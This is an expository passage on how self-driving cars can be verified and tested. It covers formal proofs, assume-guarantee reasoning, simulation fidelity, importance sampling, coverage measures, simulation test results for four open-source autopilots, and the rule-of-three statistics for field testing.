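In a platoon, the lead and rear vehicles have special roles (Sifakis, 2026). When a car joins at the back, it takes over the rear role, and the previous rear car must then follow different rules. A global model of the traffic would have to include every way platoons can form and break up.

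Proving properties of a changing system is not always harder than proving them of a static one, though. Even a fixed set of building controllers with clocks and one stopwatch may belong to a class that Henzinger and colleagues showed to be undecidable. Bloem and colleagues describe radio networks in which some questions are undecidable when the links are fixed but decidable when links can change at random. The undecidability proof relies on storing counters in orderly chains of components, which a network with unreliable links cannot keep intact.

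### Four cars at a stop sign

Sifakis and Harel use a four-way stop as an example of a failure of the whole. Four cars arrive at the same moment, one from each direction, and the rule is to give way to the car on the right. Each car has another on its right, so all four wait forever even though each obeys the rule.

The safety property still holds, since no car enters ahead of one that has priority, but the liveness property that every waiting car eventually gets across fails. Each of the four cars is guaranteed to cross only once the car on its right has gone, and all four guarantees hold whether every car crosses or none does.

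This deadlock is easy to find. Each car is either waiting or gone, which makes sixteen combinations, and a model checker would check them all instantly. A tie-break, such as letting the car from the north go first, fixes it. Human drivers usually resolve it by waving somebody through, which the rule does not mention. Finding deadlocks like this one among hundreds of vehicles on a whole map is hard because nobody knows in advance which group to examine.

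Safety properties can fail in combination too. Each car in a queue might have a proof that it will not hit the car ahead as long as that car brakes no harder than 8 m/s². If the lead car slows gently, at 2 m/s², and each car behind brakes 10% harder than the one in front to be safe, the fifteenth car brakes at 7.6 m/s² and the sixteenth at 8.4. Every proof is still correct, but the seventeenth car's proof no longer applies because the car ahead is braking too hard. A trial with ten cars would not reveal the problem.

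In 2026, Sifakis advised designers to look for such hazards during the design phase because they are hard to analyse afterwards. He and Harel had warned in 2022 that finding them during design is also difficult.

### What the street adds

A child hidden behind a parked van does not change a self-driving car's sensor readings, so the car has to behave as it would if she were not there, however good its software is. A camera on a lamp post might reveal her, but it would not show whether she is about to run. Sifakis and Harel note that better observation cannot remove all of the uncertainty.

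For a proof, an environment model has to include everything a pedestrian might do, but it doesn't have to predict what she will do. The assumption "Pedestrians can move in any direction at up to 3 m/s" covers a child chasing a ball and a man fleeing a wasp without listing either case. The best answer to Premise 4 is that a short statement like this can cover countless events its writer never thought of.

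To be safe in such a model, the car would have to slow down almost constantly. Suppose it travels at 10 m/s, takes half a second to react, and brakes at 5 m/s². It needs 2.5 seconds and 15 metres to stop, and in that time a pedestrian moving at 3 m/s can cover 7.5 metres. The car would therefore have to slow down for anybody ahead within 7.5 metres of its path, which on most streets means everybody on the pavement. It would also have to pass every parked van very slowly, because a pedestrian could be hidden behind it.

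To let the car drive at a normal speed, the engineers have to narrow the model, for example by assuming that people on the pavement stay there unless they are facing the road. Some people will then do things the model excludes. Leahy and colleagues add that environments change over time, and that an autonomous system can itself cause the change. If pedestrians learn that driverless cars always stop, they may start stepping out in front of them, and an assumption that was true when the cars arrived would become false.

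### The moon and the hazard lists

Sifakis and Harel cite a news item by the broadcaster NDTV about a Tesla whose autopilot mistook the moon for a yellow traffic light. They write that a human could never make this error, since people know that traffic lights cannot be in the sky. One news item cannot support such a strong claim, and many real traffic lights hang over the road with only sky behind them.

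The example shows how a list of what matters can omit even something predictable. Astronomers can calculate the moon's position for any night years ahead, but an engineer listing what matters on a road has no obvious reason to include it. A permissive model could cover the case without naming the moon, by allowing the perception system to report a light anywhere at any time. In that model, however, the car may brake for nonexistent lights whenever it drives, so nobody could prove that it ever reaches its destination.

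Sifakis and Harel also cite two counts to show how hard risk analysis is for self-driving cars. One is a "failure typology" of 37 cases for light vehicles, many of which they say involve imponderable events or the actions of people and animals. They cite *Pre-Crash Scenario Typology for Crash Avoidance Research*, a 2007 report from the US road safety agency NHTSA. As its title indicates, the report classifies the situations that come before crashes, not the ways a vehicle can fail. Because it dates from 2007, it is also of little use for identifying errors that only a self-driving car would make.

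The other count is 176 types of hazard in nine categories. It comes from a 2016 workshop paper in which Asim Abdulkhaleq and colleagues applied a hazard analysis method called STPA to fully automated driving. The two counts can't be meaningfully compared, because different analysts drew up the lists for different purposes. Neither is a measure of how many hazards exist, since analysts who split the categories more finely would count more.

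The second list helps explain why Sifakis and Harel think that traditional methods fail. For each hazard, engineers design one mechanism to detect it, another to contain it and another to recover from it. They could do this for 176 hazards, but those hazards form 15,400 pairs and about 893,000 groups of three, and nobody will design for each of those. Hazards on a road often have a common cause, so engineers can't assume they are independent and argue that three rare ones will almost never coincide. Heavy rain, for example, blurs the cameras, lengthens the braking distance and makes pedestrians hurry across with their heads down.

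### What a restricted domain buys

An operational design domain is the set of conditions in which a system is meant to work. Leahy and colleagues quote a definition for driving that covers the environment, geography, time of day and road features. The industry's scale of automation uses such limits to separate level 4 cars, which drive themselves only in restricted areas or circumstances, from level 5 cars, which do so anywhere. Sifakis and Harel see a significant gap between the two levels, and in 2022 they expected highway platoons of trucks to be feasible soon.

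Controlling a site helps a proof mainly because somebody can make an assumption true. An engineer can only guess that no pedestrian will enter the road on a city street, but can put that assumption into the model with some confidence for a site where the operator keeps pedestrians out with a high fence and a guard at the gate.

Restrictions on a driving domain only exclude things that somebody can name. "Dry roads, daylight, below 50 km/h" excludes snow and night driving, but a mattress that falls off a truck on a sunny afternoon is still inside the domain.

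The system also has to notice when it leaves its domain. Leahy and colleagues point out that there is no established way to tell whether a system has left its domain or the domain was described incorrectly from the start. They add that roads are relatively structured, and that the idea needs more work before it suits less structured places, such as people's homes.

### Requirements and the pedestrian test

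Even with a perfect model of the street, engineers would need a property to prove. Sifakis and Harel describe the V-model, the procedure that car safety standards recommend. Engineers start with complete requirements for the whole system, break them down into requirements for the parts, build the parts, and validate from the parts back up to the whole. Sifakis and Harel find this unrealistic even for complex systems without autonomy, because companies mostly build those by modifying old ones.

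Leahy and colleagues give the example of requiring a whole system to have fewer than one accident per million hours of daylight driving on major highways. Engineers would have to convert this into reliability targets for the sensors, control software and actuators, and then show that meeting these targets together would satisfy the overall requirement. Engineers know how to do this for conventional systems, but Leahy and colleagues regard it as a research problem for a system that interprets images and makes plans.

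Sifakis approaches requirements by dividing systems into technical ones, where a mathematical rule fixes the correct outputs, and non-technical ones, whose inputs or outputs somebody has to interpret first. He has classified autopilots both ways. In 2026 he calls an autopilot a technical system because its inputs and outputs are numerical, and uses self-driving cars as his main example of how to test such systems. *A Reference Architecture for Autonomous Networks* (Sifakis, Li and colleagues, 2025) had listed the self-driving autopilot as a non-technical system, along with football robots and drones.

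Both answers are defensible, and a simple rule from Leahy and colleagues shows why: "if you see a pedestrian, stop at least ten feet away". If the system is only the planner, its input is a list of objects such as "person, 12 metres ahead, walking left at 1 m/s". The rule is then an inequality between numbers, and the planner is a technical system. If the system is the whole car, its input is a camera image, and the rule depends on whether a patch of pixels shows a pedestrian. The patch might show a woman pushing a bicycle, a mannequin outside a shop, or a life-size photograph of a runner on the side of a bus. People would agree on whether most of these are pedestrians, but nobody has a formula that gives their answers.

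Another option is to state the requirement in terms of physical events on the street rather than the image, such as "the car never touches a person." An accident investigator can almost always establish whether a car touched someone, and checking is even easier in a simulation because the program placed the person there. Many requirements on a language model's answers can't be checked against an outside fact of this kind.

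So the division works better for requirements than for whole systems. A self-driving car has some requirements that people can check case by case, but it also contains a perception function whose correctness nobody can define. People can write good tests for those requirements because they can check each case. They can't prove that the car meets them, because a proof would have to connect the camera image to the person in the street, and that requires a definition of correct perception.

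Even the ten-foot rule isn't quite what people want, because taken literally it would keep the car standing beside a bus stop for as long as anybody was waiting there. The engineers would have to add an exception for people who do not intend to cross, and then specify how the car would detect that. Leahy and colleagues observe that people expect a human in charge to do what is "reasonable", which is very hard to turn into a list of requirements.

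### Kernels and compilers

Large proofs about real software exist. In 2009 Gerwin Klein and colleagues proved that the C code of seL4, the core of an operating system, meets its specification. Xavier Leroy led the development of CompCert, a C compiler with a proof that the machine code it produces behaves as the source program specifies. In principle these proofs can be combined, because a verified compiler carries guarantees about C code over to the machine code.

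These proofs depend on conditions that a self-driving car does not meet. Both programs have a precise specification, and people wrote every line from rules. Both receive input through a narrow interface. A program can send the kernel any request, but the kernel's designers defined what a request is, so the proof can cover them all. The 2009 proof also assumed that the hardware and the compiler work correctly.

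Size also limits what can be verified. The seL4 kernel had about 8,700 lines of C, and its proof took roughly twenty person-years. In 2018 Sifakis estimated that critical system design, which is less demanding than full proof, could handle up to hundreds of thousands of lines. He added that costs may rise exponentially with the reliability required.

A proof also applies to only one version of a system. Sifakis reports that aircraft makers buy and store enough microprocessors for an estimated fifty years of production, so that the certified hardware never changes. He contrasts this with Tesla, which was then updating its cars' software every month.

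### Promises between components

The usual method for combining proofs is assume-guarantee reasoning. If component A satisfies property P in any environment, and component B satisfies property Q as long as P holds, then A and B together satisfy Q, and proving this doesn't require listing their joint states.

For example, suppose every car in the queue is guaranteed never to brake harder than 8 m/s², whatever happens around it. At 30 m/s, a car that reacts within half a second travels at most 15 metres before it starts to brake. It then needs the same distance to stop as the car ahead, about 56 metres if both brake at the limit, so a gap of more than 15 metres prevents a collision. This argument concerns two cars, but because the same guarantee holds for every car, it covers a queue of any length without running into state explosion or undecidability.

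However, the argument holds only if the brakes are good, the road is dry, the following car is no faster than the one ahead, and nobody cuts in between. The car ahead must also stop by braking, because a car that hits a fallen tree stops in a metre or two.

Components' guarantees can depend on each other in a circle if they are all safety properties. Suppose every guarantee holds at the start, and each component satisfies its own for one more step whenever all of them have held so far. Then no guarantee can be the first to fail. This argument does not work for liveness properties, as the example of the four cars at the stop sign showed.

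Sifakis and Harel want to divide the control system of a single car similarly. The lowest level would keep the car clear of obstacles, the next would carry out manoeuvres such as overtaking, and the highest would follow the route. Engineers could then verify each level separately, under conditions on how the levels fit together. It is still unclear whether the levels will work together in time. The US standards institute NIST had proposed such an architecture, but as far as Sifakis and Harel knew in 2022, it had never got beyond modest demonstrations.

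For the learned parts they suggest "relative verification", in which engineers assume that the learned parts are correct and prove that the rest of the system is too. They expect any definition of "correct" for a learned part to be probabilistic, which fits badly with a proof about all behaviours. For example, a perception network that processes ten frames a second and is right in 99.99% of them makes an average of 3.6 errors an hour. If the errors are independent, only about one hour in 37 has none, and a proof that assumes perfect perception applies only to those hours. Real errors tend to cluster, since a network that misreads a van in one frame will probably misread it in the next. At the same average rate, clustering leaves more hours without errors but puts more errors in the other hours.

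### Free space on the road

Sifakis himself co-wrote one of the best counterexamples to Premise 3. *Correct by Design Coordination of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2022), by Marius Bozga and Sifakis, describes vehicles that share a map with a central coordinator. The coordinator uses their positions and speeds to assign each vehicle a stretch of free space, and each vehicle must stay inside its own. To do so, a car that needs 10 metres to stop must always have at least 10 metres of free space ahead of it. As long as the coordinator never lets two spaces overlap, no two vehicles can collide. If this holds at one step, it also holds at the next, however many vehicles there are.

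They also write traffic rules in a formal logic, as limits on the vehicles' speeds, and show how the coordinator can assign free space so that the vehicles obey the rules. For example, a car's space can end at the stop line when the light is red. This correct-by-construction technique guarantees the safety of the whole traffic system without a search through its joint states. Sifakis and Harel expressed hope for techniques of this kind in the same year.

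The guarantee covers only safety. A coordinator that never allocated any space would satisfy it while traffic stood still, so progress needs a separate argument.

The proof also needs a coordinator that knows where every vehicle is, and vehicles that all keep their promises. An automated warehouse can come close to meeting these conditions, since one operator owns all the vehicles and decides who may enter. An ordinary street has no coordinator, so each car has to work out its own free space from sensor data, usually with a neural network. Cyclists and pedestrians also use the street, and they have made no promises. Premise 3 is too strong as a general claim about large systems, because well-chosen promises can make the number of vehicles irrelevant. On the open road, though, the promises depend on perception and on what other people do, so Premises 2 and 4 still apply.

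## Simulation: how tests are run, chosen and related to reality

Even when engineers cannot prove that a self-driving car is safe on an open street, they can watch it drive, and simulation lets them do so without risking anyone's life. They can send a simulated child into the road a thousand times and replay exactly the same scene after every software change.

*On the Practices of Autonomous Systems Development* (Goseva-Popstojanova, Hood and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of how developers checked the autonomous components of their systems. Simulation-based testing came first with 20%, followed by unit and integration testing (19%) and manual reviews (18%). Automated model analysis, the method closest to verification, came last with 3%. Only 34 people answered this question, and they could choose several methods, so the percentages are probably shares of all the choices rather than of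 the people. The answers date from 2019, and more respondents worked on spacecraft than on any other kind of system, so the results are weak evidence about robotaxi companies today. Only 12% of the components used machine learning, so model analysis seems to have been rare even for components whose rules were written by people.

### One test from start to finish

Li, Sifakis and colleagues tested four open-source autopilots with three programs: a scenario generator, a simulator and an oracle (*Rigorous Simulation-based Testing for Autonomous Driving Systems*, 2024).

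The generator chooses the starting situation. In one test, the car under test stands at a yield sign where its road joins a main road. A second car is approaching on the main road, 90 metres before the junction, and a third is 100 metres beyond it.

The simulator then runs the scene in short cycles. At the start of each cycle, it gives each autopilot the objects visible from its car. The autopilots calculate their next speeds and positions, and the simulator updates the map.

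The oracle checks the recorded states against a list of rules. In this test the autopilot, Apollo from the Chinese company Baidu, waited until the arriving car had reached the junction, then pulled out and hit it in the side.

The oracle only has to compare the cars' coordinates to detect a collision. Li and colleagues blame whichever car hit the other with its front end.

The generator has to avoid tests that no autopilot could pass. For example, a car that starts at 20 m/s with a wall 10 metres ahead will crash whatever its software does. Li and colleagues therefore calculate starting situations from which a safe course of action exists, so that a crash points to a fault in the autopilot.

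They also needed a repeated test to give the same result. Apollo and Autoware consist of modules that run side by side, and small differences in timing can change how the car drives. The researchers forced Autoware's modules into a fixed order and switched off Apollo's multithreading. Failures found this way can also happen in normal use, but the tests would miss any that occur only with different timing.

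Road tests benefit from standard ways of describing lanes and traffic rules. Drone tests are harder to describe, according to *AutonomyLens* (Agrawal, Garapati and Zhang, 2026), because they must also include conditions that change during the flight, such as gusts of wind and lost satellite signals. Developers often have to rewrite a scenario by hand for each simulator. The paper proposes using a language model to translate scenarios between simulators and suggest new ones after a failure, but it describes an early design and reports no results. Developers of software agents also build simulated worlds, made of files and websites, where it matters whether the agent can tell that it is in a test.

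### The simulator is also a model

A simulator relies on somebody's description of roads, weather, tyres and people, so simulation also lacks the complete environment model that nobody could write down for a proof. Simulation is less demanding, though, because engineers only have to run the model, not reason about all its behaviours at once. They can include the entire neural network, and state explosion does not stop them from computing a single run.

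The results of a simulated test depend on how closely the simulation matches reality, which engineers call its fidelity. A simulation may produce crashes that are impossible on a real road, or pass a car that later crashes on one.

The tests by Li and colleagues show how this can happen. Their figures for one autopilot, LGSVL, imply that its car can start from rest and clear a 24-metre crossing in about 1.8 seconds. This requires an acceleration of at least 15 m/s², 1.5 times that of gravity, which no ordinary car can reach. Apollo's simulated car takes more than five seconds. Li and colleagues acknowledge that some of the autopilots assume excessive acceleration or braking, and that test results for them have limited value. They also gave the autopilots each object's position and speed directly, so the tests did not involve cameras or the networks that interpret images.

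The best way to check a simulation is to run the same test in simulation and in reality. Daniel Fremont and colleagues did this in 2020 with a pedestrian crossing in front of a car driven by the Apollo software, first in a simulator and then on a test track. Roughly 60% of the track runs that the simulation had predicted to be unsafe were unsafe, and more than 90% of those it had predicted to be safe were safe. Both rates are rough because the team made few track runs. In this experiment, simulation was a good way to choose which tests to run on the track, but a poor substitute for running them there.

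Simulators can also disagree with each other. In 2021, Markus Borg and colleagues used the same method to search for dangerous pedestrian scenes in two commercial simulators and got considerably different results. At least one simulator must have been wrong about the scenes where the two differed.

Developers now train simulators on recordings instead of writing every rule of behaviour by hand. Some of these simulators control the other road users. Waymo, the American robotaxi company, runs a public contest in which each entry receives about a second of recorded traffic and must produce 32 different eight-second continuations. The organisers then compare the speeds, distances between vehicles, collisions and departures from the road with what really happened.

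Other learned simulators produce the sensor data. GAIA-2, which the British company Wayve presented in 2025, generates video for several cameras at once from instructions about the weather, the road and the positions of other vehicles. Its developers compared statistics of the generated and recorded video, and checked whether vehicles appeared where the instructions specified. In February 2026 Waymo presented a simulator that generates camera and lidar data (lidar measures distances with laser pulses). Its demonstrations included scenes with a tornado and an elephant.

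Comparisons with recordings are most reliable for ordinary traffic, because that is what most recordings show. Engineers most need the simulator for rare events, such as a crash or an elephant on the road, for which they have few recordings or none. One way around this is to compare overall rates, such as how often cars crash. In 2023, Xintao Yan and colleagues checked that the cars in their learned model of a busy roundabout in Ann Arbor, Michigan, crashed about as often as real cars did there. This is much stronger evidence than realistic-looking video, but it covers only one roundabout and crashes between human drivers.

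### Failures that happen once in a million runs

Suppose a simulator is perfect and a car crashes in one run out of a million. How many runs do engineers need to estimate this probability to within 10%?

If each simulated run has probability p of ending in a crash, engineers who make n runs will see about np crashes. The relative error of their estimate of p is about 1/√(np), so they need about 100 crashes to get an error of 10%. If p is one in a million, that takes 100 million runs. At one minute of computing per run, this would take one computer 190 years, or a thousand computers ten weeks. The engineers would have to repeat the runs whenever they changed the software.

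Importance sampling avoids most of this work by making the dangerous events more common in the simulation and then correcting for the change. Suppose the car crashes only when the vehicle ahead brakes hard and a cyclist swerves at the same moment. If each event occurs independently in one run out of a thousand, both occur in one run out of a million.

The engineers now make each event occur in half of the runs, so a quarter of all runs end in a crash. Each event is now 500 times more common than in reality, so they count each crash as 1/500 × 1/500 = 1/250,000 of a crash. A quarter of 1/250,000 is one in a million, the correct answer. They get to within 10% of it after only about 300 runs.

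The method works this well because the engineers knew which events to make more common. Suppose the car also crashes when low sun dazzles its camera, again in one run in a million. If they leave low sun at its natural frequency, 300 runs will almost certainly contain no such crash. The estimate will be half the true value, but the calculated error will still be 10%.

For real traffic, nobody knows all the dangerous combinations in advance. In a 2023 *Nature* paper, Shuo Feng and colleagues trained the surrounding vehicles to find them. Their method, dense reinforcement learning, discards the long stretches in which nothing dangerous can happen and learns only from the critical moments. The trained vehicles drive normally most of the time and occasionally make a manoeuvre likely to cause a crash. Because the researchers know how much more often each manoeuvre occurs than in their model of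 normal traffic, they can correct the crash rate as in the example. They tested a real car on a track with simulated traffic around it and found that the method made evaluation 1,000 to 100,000 times faster. A speed-up of that size would reduce 100 million runs to between 1,000 and 100,000.

Speeding up simulated tests doesn't help with hazards that the simulator lacks. If a mattress can't fall off a truck in the simulator, that event has zero probability in every run, and multiplying the probability can't make it occur. More runs only give a more precise estimate of the crash rate without that hazard.

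A simulator can also miss a hazard that combines things it already contains. Sifakis cites the San Francisco power cut of December 2025, during which Waymo's robotaxis blocked roads. A simulator that tests one car at a time could include a dead traffic light, but it would not show what happens when a fleet reaches dead traffic lights in the same hour.

### Measuring how much has been tested

Engineers cannot run every test, so they want a measure of how much their tests have covered. Li and colleagues set the condition that two sets of tests with the same coverage should give about the same result. Otherwise, engineers can infer little from a high coverage figure about what another set of tests would have found.

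For ordinary software, the simplest measure is code coverage, the share of a program's lines that the tests have executed. A stricter version counts the branches taken at each decision. Both help find untested code, but even for ordinary software they do not fully meet the condition. The traffic-light program with the faulty cycle counter executes all its lines within a few minutes if cars arrive on both roads. One day of testing and fifty days therefore both reach 100% coverage, but only the longer test reveals that both lights turn green.

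Code coverage is almost useless for testing a neural network, because what the network has learned is stored in its weights, which are data. The program that runs the network performs the same multiplications and additions for every image, so testing it on a single image can execute every line.

In 2017 Kexin Pei and colleagues proposed measuring neuron coverage instead, which is the share of a network's units whose output exceeds some threshold in at least one test. This is a weak measure. In the two-unit network discussed earlier, which computes the difference between two numbers, the input (1, 0) activates one unit and (0, 1) activates the other, so two tests give full coverage of a function with infinitely many inputs. Larger networks are harder to cover, but the tester still can't tell from an active unit which situation the network has handled or whether it handled it correctly.

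Fabrice Harel-Canada and colleagues tested the idea in 2020 by generating images designed to increase neuron coverage. Tests with higher coverage revealed fewer defects, used less natural-looking images and pushed the network's answers towards a few labels. Aiming for high neuron coverage could therefore produce worse tests.

To measure scenario coverage, engineers list the features of a scene, such as road type, weather and time of day, and count how many combinations they have tested. This measure does not include the network's internals. Ten features with five values each give about 9.8 million combinations. A few dozen well-chosen scenarios can include every pair of values, such as rain at a roundabout, but they miss most combinations of three values.

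Each combination also contains many situations. Apollo's crash at the yield sign happened when the arriving car started 90 metres away. At 85 metres Apollo waited safely, and at 95 metres it merged safely unless the car ahead was at its closest position, in which case Apollo waited. If a scenario list had the entry "arriving car at 80 to 120 metres", the entry would count as covered after a test at 100 metres, and the tester would never see the crash.

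Metamorphic testing is useful when the tester does not know the right answer, which is often the case. For example, nobody can say exactly how far a car should steer in a given photograph, but it should steer about the same after the tester adds light rain to the picture. The tester can therefore compare the two outputs without knowing the correct output for either.

Zhi Quan Zhou and Liqun Sun used this method in 2019 to test the part of Apollo that detects obstacles with lidar. They added random points to the scans, outside the area in which the car could drive, where extra points should not make an obstacle disappear. The software reported fewer obstacles in 27 of 1,000 scans when they added 10 points, and in 335 when they added 1,000. The method found these errors without anyone labelling obstacles, but it can only find inconsistencies, so it would not catch a detector that misses the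 same pedestrian with and without the added points.

### Four autopilots at the junction

Li and colleagues tried to use far fewer scenarios by dividing every journey into three kinds of situation. In a road situation, the car has no junction ahead and only has to obey speed limits and respond to whatever is in front of it. In a merging situation, it joins a road or lane where other vehicles have priority. In a crossing situation, its route crosses someone else's.

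They tested merging at a yield sign, changing lanes, crossing at a yield sign and crossing at traffic lights. They did not test road situations, which they considered easier and partly covered by the others.

In each of these the car has to decide whether to wait or go, and the dangerous cases are those where it has barely enough room to go. To find them, the researchers needed to know each car's braking distance, how long it takes to accelerate over a given distance, and its speed at the end of that distance. Three of the autopilots define their acceleration and braking explicitly. For the fourth, Carla, the researchers measured braking distance by moving an obstacle further away until the car stopped in time.

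When Apollo approaches a merge at 10 m/s, it needs 17.3 metres to stop, so the test starts 17.3 metres before the junction, the last point from which it can still stop in time. If it accelerates instead, it reaches the junction in 1.6 seconds. The arriving car may be driving at the speed limit of 80 km/h, or 22.2 m/s. In those 1.6 seconds, it would cover 35.6 metres, and it would then need another 59.5 metres to stop. In this worst case, accelerating is safe only if the arriving car starts at least 95.1 metres away.

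Apollo must also be able to stop behind the car ahead. It reaches the junction at 11 to 12 m/s and needs 21.8 metres to stop from that speed. So the critical case is an arriving car at 95.1 metres and a car ahead at 21.8 metres.

The other calculations follow the same pattern. In a lane change, the car keeps its speed and travels 13.5 metres before it reaches the next lane. At a crossing with a yield sign, it has to clear a 24-metre zone before the arriving car reaches it. At traffic lights, the signal turns yellow as the test begins. The car has to enter during the three seconds of yellow and leave before the side road gets its green light, two seconds after the yellow ends.

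The generator then varied both distances between 0 and 320 metres, first in steps of 40 metres and then in smaller steps wherever the outcome changed from waiting to going. In all, the researchers ran 14,506 tests and found 3,962 defects.

| Defects found | Apollo | Autoware | Carla | LGSVL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merging at a yield sign | 8 of 1,002 | 176 of 979 | 102 of 1,137 | 495 of 1,569 |
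| Changing lanes | 894 of 2,688 | 0 of 381 | 209 of 1,191 | 179 of 1,707 |
| Crossing at a yield sign | 500 of 903 | 329 of 849 | 432 of 910 | 558 of 960 |
| Crossing at traffic lights | 17 of 61 | 10 of 60 | 0 of 56 | 53 of 53 |
| Total | 1,419 of 4,654 (30%) | 515 of 2,269 (23%) | 743 of 3,294 (23%) | 1,285 of 4,289 (30%) |

The defects include 1,405 collisions and 1,678 violations of rules such as "never stop inside the crossing". In another 667 tests Apollo's software failed during a lane change, and in 212 it got stuck halfway and blocked the arriving car. LGSVL failed every traffic-light test. In most of them it set off on green, braked when it detected yellow, and stopped in the middle of the junction.

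These percentages are not crash rates, because the generator deliberately added tests where the outcome changed, and most of the defects occurred there. A low count can also mean that a car hardly moved. Autoware had no defects in lane changes because it never changed lanes in any of its 381 tests, even when the target lane was clear for 320 metres ahead and behind. Carla had no defects at traffic lights partly because it never crossed when it approached at 10 m/s or more, although the calculations showed that it could have crossed safely.

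Li and colleagues expect readers to object that commercial autopilots are better than free ones, and they concede that companies build them with more care. Their results don't measure how much better commercial autopilots are. They do show that a calculation can find crashes that random tests would probably miss. For example, Apollo crashes at the yield sign only if the arriving car starts between 85 and 95 metres away, which is about 3% of the range they tested.

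### Passing the hard test and failing the easy one

Testing only critical cases saves work if a car that passes a hard case will also pass the easier ones. Li and colleagues call this assumption the principle of rationality. For example, a car that can merge safely with a certain amount of room should also be able to merge safely with more, so one passed test at the critical distances would let the tester skip all larger distances.

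In 2026 Sifakis wrote that experiments by Li and colleagues show this assumption to be false for AI driving agents. Their study also relies on the assumption.

The clearest example is the test at the yield sign. Apollo starts from rest, the arriving car is 90 metres away, and only the position of the car ahead changes:

| Distance to the car ahead | What Apollo did |
|---|---|
| 0 m | waited |
| 5 to 30 m | merged safely |
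| 35 to 85 m | waited |
| 90 to 320 m | drove into the arriving car |

More room ahead led to a crash, though it should have made the merge easier. Apollo failed similarly in lane changes at 10 m/s. With the arriving car 60 metres behind, Apollo changed lanes safely when the car ahead was 60 to 70 metres away, but the arriving car hit Apollo when the car ahead was 75 metres away or more. Apollo had 23 collisions across all its tests, 19 of them in cases that should have been easier than ones it had already passed. LGSVL showed the same pattern in a lane change at 20 m/s with the arriving car 30 metres away. It succeeded with 5 or 10 metres to the car ahead and crashed with 15 or more.

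Sometimes the car drove more cautiously when it had more room. When Apollo approached the merge at 15 m/s, it usually went first if the arriving car was 65 to 80 metres away, but waited if it was 90 to 150 metres away. Li and colleagues traced this to the arriving car, which had time at the larger distances to move over within its lane and drive past, but at the smaller ones had to stop and let Apollo in.

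Something similar may explain the crashes. A car just beyond the junction is also in the way of the arriving car, which has to slow down, giving Apollo more time. The supposedly harder case may therefore have been easier in practice. Apollo was still wrong to pull out in front of the arriving car, but the example suggests that part of the problem is ranking cases by difficulty, which is hard when the other cars react too.

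The study also supports a general claim about AI less strongly than Sifakis suggests. The tests bypassed the networks that interpret camera images, and two of the four autopilots are driving programs that come with simulators. Li and colleagues write that such anomalies may be inherent in neural networks or may result from "sloppy design". Their results rule out the assumption for these four programs. Testers would have to check it for any other autopilot, which they can do with a metamorphic test, giving the car more room and seeing whether a safe manoeuvre becomes unsafe.

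Apollo's brakes cause a related difficulty because they take time to build up force. When Apollo brakes from 20 m/s, it stops in 50 metres, and it covers the last 20.4 metres after slowing to 15 m/s. If a test starts at 15 m/s, Apollo needs 31.7 metres to stop. Two cars in the same place at the same speed can therefore behave differently depending on what they were doing a second earlier, and a test that specifies only positions and speeds covers just one of those histories.

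### The dispute over simulated miles

Companies often report how far their software has driven in simulation. In *对话图灵奖得主希发基思* ("A conversation with the Turing Award winner Sifakis"), the Chinese business journalist 肖 (2026) asked Sifakis about American claims of 10 to 11 billion simulated miles without an accident. Sifakis replied that such a claim is meaningless from a technical standpoint. In his view, the miles are meaningful only if the company explains how they relate to real driving and states the weather, the road conditions and the vehicle's configuration. He added that without a coverage criterion, nobody has a scientific basis for calling a robotaxi safe.

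Sifakis has a commercial connection to this subject. Since June 2026 he has been chief scientific adviser to CaoCao Mobility's AI centre. CaoCao is a Chinese ride-hailing company that plans to expand its robotaxi fleet from about a hundred cars to 100,000 by 2030. In the interview he also called China's approach of setting rules and testing for compliance a long-term advantage over the American practice of letting manufacturers publish their own statistics. But he made the same objection to simulated miles two years before taking the post, in the paper with Li and colleagues.

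He is right to object to a mileage count alone. A billion miles on a dry, empty motorway would include hardly any of the situations in which Apollo crashed, while a few thousand well-chosen tests found them all. The software also changes constantly, so most of the miles in a running total come from versions no longer in use.

However, complete code coverage of even a tiny program can miss a fatal error, as the traffic-light counter shows. He therefore expects too much of a coverage criterion when he presents coverage in the interview as a way to prove that tests have included every possible danger. He also says that the theory is already mature for traditional software.

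The article includes no reply from the American companies. Waymo might reply that its published methods do not rely on a mileage total. In one of them, described in 2022, Kristofer Kusano and colleagues at Waymo simulate situations that could lead to a crash and compare the software with a model of a human driver who is always attentive. This comparison sets a standard for passing, which a mileage total does not. Li and colleagues object that software can do better than people on average and still fail where a person would have succeeded. That is a fair objection to treating the comparison as proof of safety, though a city deciding whether to allow robotaxis will also want to know how the software does on average.

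CaoCao's own project starts with a single task, stopping to let passengers in and out, and will check simulated results against tests with real cars. Sifakis told 肖 that driving involves about 15 manoeuvres, and that engineers can validate each one separately but validating their combinations is harder. Fifteen manoeuvres allow 225 sequences of two and 3,375 sequences of three, even without varying the weather or traffic. Testing each manoeuvre separately would be enough only if the car performed it equally well whatever came before, and Apollo's brakes show that this is not always true.

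Importance sampling already provides part of the link between simulated and real miles that Sifakis wants. It weights each simulated crash by how often its circumstances occur in real traffic, which gives an estimated crash rate per real mile. The estimate can be no more accurate than those frequencies, which engineers have to measure on real roads.

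## Field testing: how much can be learned from miles and hours

Road testing exposes a car to hazards such as mattresses in the road, low sun and power cuts at their true frequency, which a simulator can only estimate. But engineers can't choose which hazards the car encounters, and the failures they care about most are so rare that a test car will probably encounter none of them. Much of the value of field testing therefore depends on what engineers can infer from miles in which nothing went wrong.

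### The rule of three

Suppose each mile independently has probability p of a failure. The chance of driving n miles without one is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is very close to e^(−pn) when p is small. The 95% upper limit on p is the value at which n miles without a failure would have a 5% chance. Solving e^(−pn) = 0.05 gives pn = 2.996, so the limit is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

If a car drives 3,000 miles without a failure, the 95% upper confidence limit on its failure rate is one per 1,000 miles. A car with a higher rate would have had less than a 5% chance of driving that far without a failure. This does not mean that the true rate has a 95% probability of being below the limit.

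*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND report by Kalra and Paddock, applied this reasoning to deaths on American roads, then 1.09 per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that self-driving cars are no deadlier than human drivers, a fleet would have to drive about 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need 12.5 years to cover that distance.

Even a good fleet could easily fail this test. A fleet exactly as deadly as human drivers would pass only 5% of the time. A fleet half as deadly would pass 22% of the time, and one a tenth as deadly would pass 74% of the time. After a single death, the requirement rises to about 435 million miles.

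Measuring the death rate takes much longer than putting an upper limit on it. Kalra and Paddock calculate that estimating the rate to within 20% requires observing about 96 deaths. At the human rate, that would take 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same hundred cars. Injuries are much easier to study because human drivers have about 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles. Four million miles without an injury would be enough to show that a fleet does no worse than human drivers.

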